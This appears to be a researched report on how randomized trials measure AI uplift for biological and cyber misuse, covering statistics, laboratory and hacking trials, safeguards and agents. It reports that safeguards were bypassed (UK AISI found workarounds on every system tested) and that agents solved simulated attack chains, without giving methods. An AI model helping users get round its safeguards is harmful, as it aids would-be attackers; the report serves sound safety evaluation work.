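An employer that gives out an AI tool by lottery can later count documents, sales or new hires. But researchers who study misuse can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, and real attacks are too rare to compare how many happen with and without AI. They instead use a stand-in task, which is safe but shares the difficulties of the dangerous one. In biology this might be harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills to making a dangerous virus, and in hacking it might be an attack on a simulated network.

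### What a good stand-in needs

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, list five requirements in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. From most to least important, they want a task to be:

- safe, even when a beginner makes a likely mistake
- resolving, meaning that few or no people can complete it without AI
- representative of what an attacker with specified skills and resources would have to do
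- segmented, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next
- objective, with results that depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion

Making a task both safe and representative is hard. Hong and colleagues gave the beginners in their trial a fully stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to find equipment and materials. They also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

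Different stand-in tasks can produce different results. When Zhang and colleagues tested novices on biology questions on a screen, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

Another option is to have experts judge written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which people with little or no relevant training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI estimated how likely each was to succeed. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A plan can cover a whole attack, which no laboratory trial can safely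 do, but the outcome measured is then an expert's opinion of a plan that nobody has carried out.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one task doesn't rule out uplift by another route. For example, an attacker might have a choice of two routes, which succeed 2% and 1% of the time without AI. If AI didn't help with the first but raised success on the second to 10%, a trial of the first route would find no uplift. Yet an attacker who picked the better route would see their chance of success rise from 2% to 10%.

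Uplift on one task can also exaggerate the danger, because an attack requires several things to go right. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reports that many experts said no single technical step blocks every attempt, and that removing one wouldn't make every attempt succeed. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI raises the chance at one barrier to 40%, four in 1,000 succeed. A trial of that barrier alone would show an uplift of 30 percentage points, even though the chance of a successful attack rose by only 0.3 points.

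### The arithmetic of rare success

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

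| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A slightly longer formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 75 people for the first row. A worked example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 for the second.

With 72 people per group, a rise from 5% to 10% would mean about four successes in one group and seven in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 430 per group, the same rise would mean about 22 and 43 successes. At the laboratory trial's cost of $12,400 per participant, a trial of that size, with 860 people in total, would cost nearly $11 million.

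Researchers also have to guess the success rates before they start. Hong and colleagues expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, so they calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power. Only 7% of the control group finished. At that rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from about 7% to 12%.

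### What a null result rules out

A result that is "not significant" is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it finished the core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. In percentage points, the interval runs from a fall of about 10 to a rise of about 7. That excludes the 22-point gain the researchers had planned to detect, but not a doubling of the success rate.

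Even a trial in which nobody succeeds leaves room for a real danger. If none of 50 people complete a task, the true success rate could still be about 6%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people.)

### Learning more from each participant

Researchers can use fewer participants if they record more than whether each person finishes a task. For example, if a task has four steps and people have a 50% chance of passing each step without AI and a 60% chance with it, only about 6% of the control group and 13% of the treatment group will finish.

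| What the researchers compare | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Whether people finish all four steps | 300 |
| Results on every step that people reach | 190 |
| Results on all four steps, with everyone attempting each one | 96 |

The last row of the table shows the segmented design that the Los Alamos researchers recommend. Someone who fails the first step gets a finished version of it and goes on to the second. This also avoids the bias that arises if AI changes who reaches the later steps. The real reduction in sample size would be smaller than the table shows, because someone who is good at one step is often good at the next.

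Progress on early steps matters for safety only if it leads to success. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but AI might also help people start a task without helping them get past the hardest part.

Recording steps can also show why people fail, if the records are accurate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a reanalysis of the laboratory trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing an early step that they could do on a computer, but their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of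 56) using the original count. Bad advice from the AI may therefore explain some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

Measuring time to success can reveal an effect that doesn't appear in completion rates. Suppose 60% of both groups finish within eight weeks, but finishers take four weeks with AI and six without it. The completion rates are the same, so researchers can instead compare the average time to finish, counting eight weeks for anyone who hasn't finished by then. That average is 5.6 weeks with AI and 6.8 without it. But if only 5% of each group finish, the difference shrinks from 1.2 weeks to 0.1, so this measure helps little when success is very rare.

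Researchers can also pool results from several tasks. Hong and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect on each task but pulls the estimates towards a common average, especially where there is little data. Five small gains that are each inconclusive can together be fairly strong evidence. The average is less useful if AI helps a lot with one task and not at all with the others, since an attacker might need help with only that one.

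With so many possible outcomes, researchers are more likely to find an effect by chance. If AI does nothing and they test five independent outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They can guard against this by choosing the main outcome and the analysis in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They added the pooled model afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than if they had planned it.

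Gupta and colleagues also recommend that researchers decide in advance how much uplift counts as material, and keep preliminary warning signs separate from confirmed findings. In their own study, they measured how much AI improves an existing plan by comparing plans people wrote without AI on one day with revisions the same people made with AI on another. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

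### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies should describe how people behave with AI instead of testing hypotheses. In their pilot, published in December 2025, ten employees with no laboratory biology experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that took about three days. Five randomly chosen people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each person worked alone and could try twice, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

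| Measure of success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. With five people per group, a standard test can't reach significance unless the groups differ by at least four people. Neither the pilot nor the larger laboratory trial found a significant result, but the pilot rules out far less. Its 95% confidence interval on the first measure runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 73.

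The Los Alamos researchers think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for formal tests to make sense. They would prefer detailed records of what people do and where they go wrong. While preparing the pilot, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist. People who used o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that such observations could lead to new safeguards, such as models that refuse to explain how to operate certain laboratory equipment.

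They also offer a rule of thumb for the minimum size of the treatment group, which is 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that is 100 people. They justify this as a way to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but the chance of giving up and the chance of uplift are different quantities. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

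With random assignment, differences between people widen the confidence interval but don't bias the estimate, so they are a weaker objection to measuring uplift than the researchers suggest. Observers who see a false instruction confuse someone still can't tell whether that person would have done better with a search engine. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends estimating the size of an effect instead of testing only its direction. An estimate with a wide interval is still useful, because other researchers can combine it with later results. Companies that tie safeguards to a threshold also need to know roughly how large the uplift is.

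Researchers can do both in the same trial. The Los Alamos researchers suggest running one or more large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into benchmarks that anyone can run on new models.

### Novices or experts

Many uplift trials recruit novices, partly because a large group of people with similar skills is easier to find among them. The main objection is that uplift for experts comes first and matters more. Experts know what to ask, can recognize a wrong answer, and may need help with only one step. The suspect in the 2001 US anthrax attacks was an expert, a biodefence scientist. If a company waits for novices to succeed before acting, AI may already have been helping more capable people for years.

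But far more people lack advanced training. Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology and 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In his scenario, AI raises the share able to make a virus from 20% to 40% of the first group and from 1% to 11% of the second. That adds 30,000 capable people with PhDs and 2 million with bachelor's degrees. The second group adds more attempts even though he assumes that a capable person with a PhD is five times as likely to try as one with a bachelor's degree. This argument concerns the eventual size of the risk, though, and doesn't address the point that experts would provide an earlier warning.

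Trials with experts could also need fewer people, because experts succeed more often. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% takes about 90 people per group. Having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, could reduce the number further. However, it is difficult to find enough experts and two equally hard tasks.

Novice trials are still useful for settling how much people can do without AI, which experts disagreed about. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virology experts, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result of the laboratory trial before it was known.

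| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology experts, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. With 5 successes among 76 people, the 95% confidence interval for the control group runs from about 3% to 14%, which excludes the virology experts' estimate of 30% but includes the full group's 12%. This baseline applies to beginners who have eight weeks and a stocked laboratory, and someone starting without equipment or supplies would probably do worse.

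### From a trial result to a risk

The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

The risk would probably rise less than fivefold, because better laboratory skills don't affect every cause of an outbreak. If a third of the original risk came from people whose chances of causing an outbreak rise in proportion to novices' success, multiplying that part by five would raise the total from 0.3% to 0.7%. But the forecasters may also have reasoned that a model able to produce such a result would be dangerous in other ways, so the increase of 0.4 percentage points is not an estimate of the harm from the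 laboratory uplift alone.

The forecasters also disagreed widely about the starting risk. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing that AI had helped much less in the trial than most had expected. Even so, 30 left their forecast of the outbreak risk unchanged, while 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Their views on future risk also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so the agreement isn't strong evidence of accuracy.

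Forecasts about hypothetical results can also be a poor guide to what people will think when those results arrive. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Yet the 77 forecasters in the later survey gave a median of 0.3%. The two groups had different members and answered slightly different questions, so their answers don't directly contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat the 0.7% as a reliable conversion.

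Righetti estimates the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group by multiplying estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many would escape detection, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helped attackers plan, he estimates that this chance would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%, a similar relative increase, though his figures may have influenced theirs.

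These models are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how likely an epidemic is. In the earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A government could reasonably cite that drop as an argument for screening, even if it doubted both figures.

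Nobody can check such forecasts by waiting for outbreaks, because a risk of 0.3% a year means one outbreak every 330 years on average, and 0.7% means one every 140. Researchers can check predictions of trial results much sooner. After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

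## What randomized trials have shown in biology and hacking

Beginners with AI do much better on most written biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. In laboratory work, and in hacking with 2025 chatbots, the measured gains have mostly been small enough that they could be due to chance. AI agents from 2026 have completed hacking challenges that almost no human participant, with or without a chatbot, could finish.

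### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues describe the largest trial of hands-on biology, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organizers taught them laboratory safety and told them what to achieve, but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

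The network blocked AI for the control group, and few people seem to have got round the block. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants reported occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of sessions. If everyone in the other group used AI at least once, the first stage (the difference between the groups in the share who used AI) is about 0.95, so noncompliance can explain very little of the result. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without those four people.

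| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the combination the researchers had chosen as their main outcome. This needs no special explanation, because so few people completed the combination. The percentages imply that about 14 people with AI and 9 without it produced the virus, and that about 12 and 14 completed the cloning. The last row counts only people who did both as well as the cell culture, which was four people with AI and five without it. If two more of the people who produced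 the virus with AI had also completed the cloning, the AI group would have come out ahead.

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI had no large effect but may have had a modest one. Both conclusions rest largely on their pooled model of all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, which suggests a modest effect. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and its upper end is low enough to count against a large effect. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

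Whether this rules out a "large" effect depends on how "large" is defined. On a task that 18% of people complete with the internet alone, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that 47% complete it with AI. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a ratio of 2.25 on the core tasks and a gain of 15 percentage points. The pooled model doesn't exclude that ratio. The trial does exclude that gain, but partly because so few people in either group finished.

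The strongest evidence of a gain on any one task comes from cell culture, where people must keep human cells alive over several generations. The success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +29. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was 17 points and statistically significant. Having AI could itself affect attendance, but the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12), so this is less of a worry than usual.

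Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a small early lead shows up again at every later step. This makes the result more likely to occur by chance than it would be with 22 independent steps, where it would almost never happen. An analysis of how far each person got puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

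Results for single tasks are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because participants chose how to divide their time. If having AI led people to spend longer on cell culture, it could have raised their success there and lowered it in cloning. The AI group also had other sources of help. Its members sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

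### Written tasks

In the early randomized studies of biological misuse, participants did only written work. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned attacks, some with a chatbot from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. Also in 2024, OpenAI randomly assigned 100 biologists and students to answer questions with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both studies were small and tested models that are long out of date.

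By 2025, results on written tasks looked very different. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI access, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The 4.16-fold gain they report is a ratio of odds.

The study is less solid than its narrow margin of error suggests. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy worked on six of the eight problem sets, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Alternating isn't random assignment, and what a person learned from AI on one task could help on the next one without it. The other 47 people had scientific backgrounds and could program. The researchers assigned them at random, and each typically did a single task. Because only ten people worked on most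 of the problem sets, the study can't show much about how novices in general would do. Some participants also had prior experience testing AI models or writing prompts for them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If having the paper explains the result, AI may help on such problems mainly by finding the right source, and a trial whose control group already has that source would show little uplift.

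UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a gain of similar size. Non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute did not publish the group sizes or success rates, and the ratio is hard to interpret without the rates. It could mean that AI raised the success rate from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%.

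UK AISI also mentions internal studies in which novices with a chatbot succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more succeeded more often. This is weak evidence of uplift, because it doesn't show how novices without a chatbot would have done, and more motivated participants may have both used the chatbot more and worked harder.

### Trials in company system cards

AI companies also run trials before they release a model and describe them in system cards, the technical reports published with the model. For the Claude Mythos Preview card (April 2026), Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a virology protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

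The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group of six people, who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so the trial measured only partial progress towards one. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

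The card doesn't explain how Anthropic decided who would get which model, and a comparison with six people is unreliable however the company chose them. An earlier trial shows why small comparisons are unreliable. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people who used its successor. The Opus 4.5 users had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, so the extra day or chance could explain the difference. It would be rash to conclude from groups of ten that the newer model was worse.

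In the same card, Anthropic describes another exercise as an uplift trial, but all ten participants had AI, so it can't measure uplift. Experts judged how much the model had helped and compared the results with those of earlier models. This can reveal weaknesses in a model, such as elaborating on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it.

In the Amazon-led study, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans, 139 of them in biology, and Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. But they counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Their result is therefore compatible with a gain that another study would have reported as its main finding.

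### Why written tasks show more uplift than bench work

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the trial by Hong and colleagues with the one by Zhang and colleagues, and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

The simplest explanation is that a chatbot can produce the text that a written task requires. A novice who pastes in the question and copies out the answer will score about as well as the model does alone. Many of Zhang and colleagues' participants would have scored higher by doing this. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model working alone scored 49%. Novices clearly beat the models on only one set, and some participants had found questions from that set online, so they may have had help from more than AI. In a laboratory, a person has to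 carry out the model's advice by hand.

Time matters too, because it lets the control group catch up. Suppose a task requires a sound plan and careful execution. In one afternoon, 20% of novices can write a sound plan with the internet and 80% can with AI, so a written test shows a fourfold gain. If only one novice in ten can carry out a sound plan, 2% would succeed in the laboratory without AI and 8% with it. That is still a fourfold gain, but the difference has fallen from 60 percentage points to 6. If both groups had eight weeks instead, people without AI could watch videos, learn from their failures and try again, and perhaps 60% of them would end up with a sound plan. If the AI group stayed at 80%, the success rates would be 6% and 8%, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. This would mean that AI mostly saves time, which fits the finding that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about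 six days sooner.

Laboratory work also exposes mistakes that a grader might miss. A written protocol can look complete and still contain an error that ruins the experiment, such as one that kills a cell culture. UK AISI therefore had a selection of protocols tested in a laboratory. This testing supports its scoring method, but it doesn't show that the non-experts who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

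*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) disputes the common conclusion that beginners fail because they lack manual skill. It argues that this conclusion confuses basic laboratory technique with the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It estimates that people can learn the basic techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but take years to learn diagnosis. The evidence is mostly the large number of students and amateurs who have picked up the basics. Many of them had teachers, so it doesn't show how quickly someone working alone would learn.

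The Active Site trial gives them some support. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without an instructor, although the researchers had expected it to depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. More than four-fifths of both groups failed at cloning. Cloning begins with decisions that people make at a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that many in the AI group had already made mistakes at that stage. The 2025 models also handled poorly written prompts, which beginners are likely to write, much less well than 2026 models did. Newer models could therefore help more even if nobody's manual skill improved.

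Comparing separate studies can't settle how much each of these reasons matters, because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and time limits. A better test would add a third group to a laboratory trial of harmless tasks and give it instructions that experts had written and checked. If that group did no better than people with the internet, the main difficulty would be carrying out the instructions, and improving written advice would hardly help, whatever its source. If it did much better, the barrier would be the quality of the advice, and uplift would probably grow as models improve.

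Repeating the original trial with current models would also be informative. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, but no results from a repeat appear to have been published by early December 2026. The best laboratory evidence is therefore still about models that were new in summer 2025.

### RAND's hacking trial

The largest randomized trial in hacking was run by RAND for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half had AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. Participants had eight hours to work through three simulated attacks, each a chain of challenges.

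Few of the effects were statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could show little about how much AI raises full completion. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND treats this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more, but even that may be too strong. If the two skill levels were equal in size, each estimate would compare about 39 people with AI to 39 without. The margin of error could then be as large as 22 points either way for each estimate, and it would be larger for the difference between them.

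Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. The comparisons also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true speedup would be greater than 2.2 times.

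AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them throughout. In the laboratory trial, people with AI similarly got further but did not finish more often. But both trials have the most data on early steps. If only a handful of people reach the last question, even a large effect there would be hard to detect. Researchers could test RAND's explanation by giving everyone a short introductory course before randomly assigning access to AI. If AI mainly helps people get started, the course should remove most of its advantage.

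If AI does help beginners start, it could matter even when it doesn't help them finish. Someone who would have given up in the first hour, and never become a threat, may make a little progress and come back the next day. The trial gave people eight hours, which is too short to show whether they would succeed if they kept trying. RAND nonetheless advises companies to prepare for attackers who keep trying for longer.

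A much larger comparison suggests the opposite about who gains most. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition run by Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with agents and less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned, so weak teams that used agents may have differed from weak teams that didn't. The competition also involved agents rather than chatbots. A chatbot's explanations are most useful to people who know little, but an agent takes actions, and an inexperienced team may not notice when those actions are mistaken.

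### Refusals as part of the treatment

Half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up questions, which RAND counts as a loss of efficiency. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place, as the public would use them.

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their result is closer to what a beginner could do if a public model's filters failed. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This suggests that refusals did little to reduce the uplift in that study, although some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and some questions may not have triggered any safeguard.

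Trials can reasonably test a model with or without its safeguards, but the two approaches measure different things. A reader comparing a biology trial with a hacking trial can therefore mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference between the fields. Ideally, a trial would include both versions of the same model. Suppose 10% of people complete a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, 30% with an unrestricted model and 16% with the restricted version. The unrestricted model adds 20 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 14 of them. If researchers tested only the restricted version, they would find an uplift of 6 points but couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the safeguards were strong. The distinction matters because safeguards can fail suddenly when someone publishes a way around them.

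Companies could test their safeguards with a randomized trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Randomly assigning vetted volunteers to one form or the other would measure what those safeguards achieve. Amazon made a similar comparison over time. Gupta and colleagues report that the company retrained its model and updated its filters after a study found material uplift in the radiological domain, and that results in follow-up tests no longer exceeded the thresholds.

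Researchers can keep everyone in the comparison, including participants whose requests the AI refused, and report how often refusals occurred. Excluding those participants would be a mistake, because people who ask detailed questions about the hard part of a task are more likely to trigger a refusal than those who never get that far. Their exclusion would remove the most advanced people from the AI group and nobody from the control group.

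Volunteers also behave differently from attackers. A trial may understate how well safeguards work, because a volunteer in an approved study has little to fear from repeatedly rephrasing a forbidden request, while a company may ban an attacker who does so. But an attacker who meets a refusal can switch to a less restricted model or find an expert's workaround. UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Finding one took its experts ten minutes, and finding another, on a model released six months later, took more than seven hours. A novice would probably need far longer unless someone shared a working method.

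### Agents compared with assisted humans

The human results from RAND's trial were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, running models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only for minor problems such as an unresponsive program.

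This follow-up was not randomized, but randomization was hardly necessary. Randomization matters most when an effect is small enough that some other difference between the groups could have produced it. Here, almost none of the 157 people had finished the harder challenges in eight hours, while the agent finished all of them, a gap too large for any plausible difference in motivation or luck to explain.

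The follow-up doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using newer models and how much came from using them as agents that could run commands themselves. People in the trial had used chatbots and typed the commands. The follow-up also doesn't show how beginners would have done with the agent, because the researchers operated it. Sperisen and colleagues think anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result. This seems likely, but some beginners might still give up during installation or trust the agent when it was wrong.

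Sperisen and colleagues also saw some contamination between runs, when one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a finding about real attacks, where an earlier intruder may have left a way in. For measurement, it is a spillover that researchers can prevent by resetting the target before every run.

Uplift keeps its definition when the AI does most of the work, but it comes to depend less on how well people use advice and more on whether they hand over the task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, and novices working by themselves succeed in 10%. If 60% of novices with access delegate the whole task and the rest do it themselves, the success rate with access is

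0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%

A randomized trial would find an uplift of 48 percentage points. If everyone had learned to delegate by the following year, the same agent would produce an uplift of 80 points. In this situation, a trial would measure present uplift better than a test of the agent alone, but would predict future uplift less well.

People can also make the result worse by staying involved, as many of Zhang and colleagues' novices did. In Anthropic's virology trial, five runs by Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for biologists using the same model. Five runs are too few to distinguish the two, but we see no sign that the biologists' training added much to the written result. If that holds in larger studies, companies could replace some expensive written trials with agent runs and reserve human participants for hands-on tasks.

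To measure what people and AI each contribute, researchers need results for people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) took a step toward this by giving volunteers at a hacking competition an AI assistant, recording their exchanges with it, and running agents on the same challenges at the same time. The volunteers chose to take part, so their results can't show the effect of having the assistant. Organizers of such an event could fairly easily assign the assistant by random draw, although contestants who lost the draw might object to competing without AI.

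An agent's success rate also depends on how much computing power its user pays for. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by about the same amount, with no levelling off within the range tested. An uplift figure for an agent therefore means little without a computing budget, as does one for a person without a time limit. A trial might allow each participant $20 of computing power if the concern is amateurs, or thousands of dollars' worth if it is a criminal group.

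Even the success rate may be the wrong outcome to measure, because a person with AI agents can attack many systems at once and needs only a few of those attacks to succeed. Suppose a skilled attacker working by hand makes ten attempts a month and succeeds in half, while a novice's agents make 1,000 and succeed in 5%. The skilled attacker breaks into five systems and the novice into 50, yet a trial that gives each participant a single target would rank the novice far lower. Researchers could give participants a large set of simulated targets and count how many they compromise with a fixed amount of time and money. Sperisen and colleagues would also add defenders who can detect an attack and respond, because without them agents now solve challenges so easily that the results don't distinguish one model from the next.

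## Ethical and security limits, and a lottery for restricted models

Researchers who run a randomized trial have to justify withholding a tool from some of the people who want it. In biology and hacking, they also have to justify giving it to the others, who may gain abilities that they could use to harm people.

### When drawing lots is fair

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Selecting People Randomly* (1984) that the case for choosing people by lot rests on fairness. If several people have equal claims to something and there isn't enough for everyone, picking one of them for no good reason wrongs the others. A lottery treats their claims as equal. Broome later described an equal chance of getting something as a partial substitute for getting it.

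By this argument, a lottery for AI licences is fair among employees who do similar work. The usual alternatives are often less neutral. First come, first served favours people who hear about the licences early, and managers may favour people they like.

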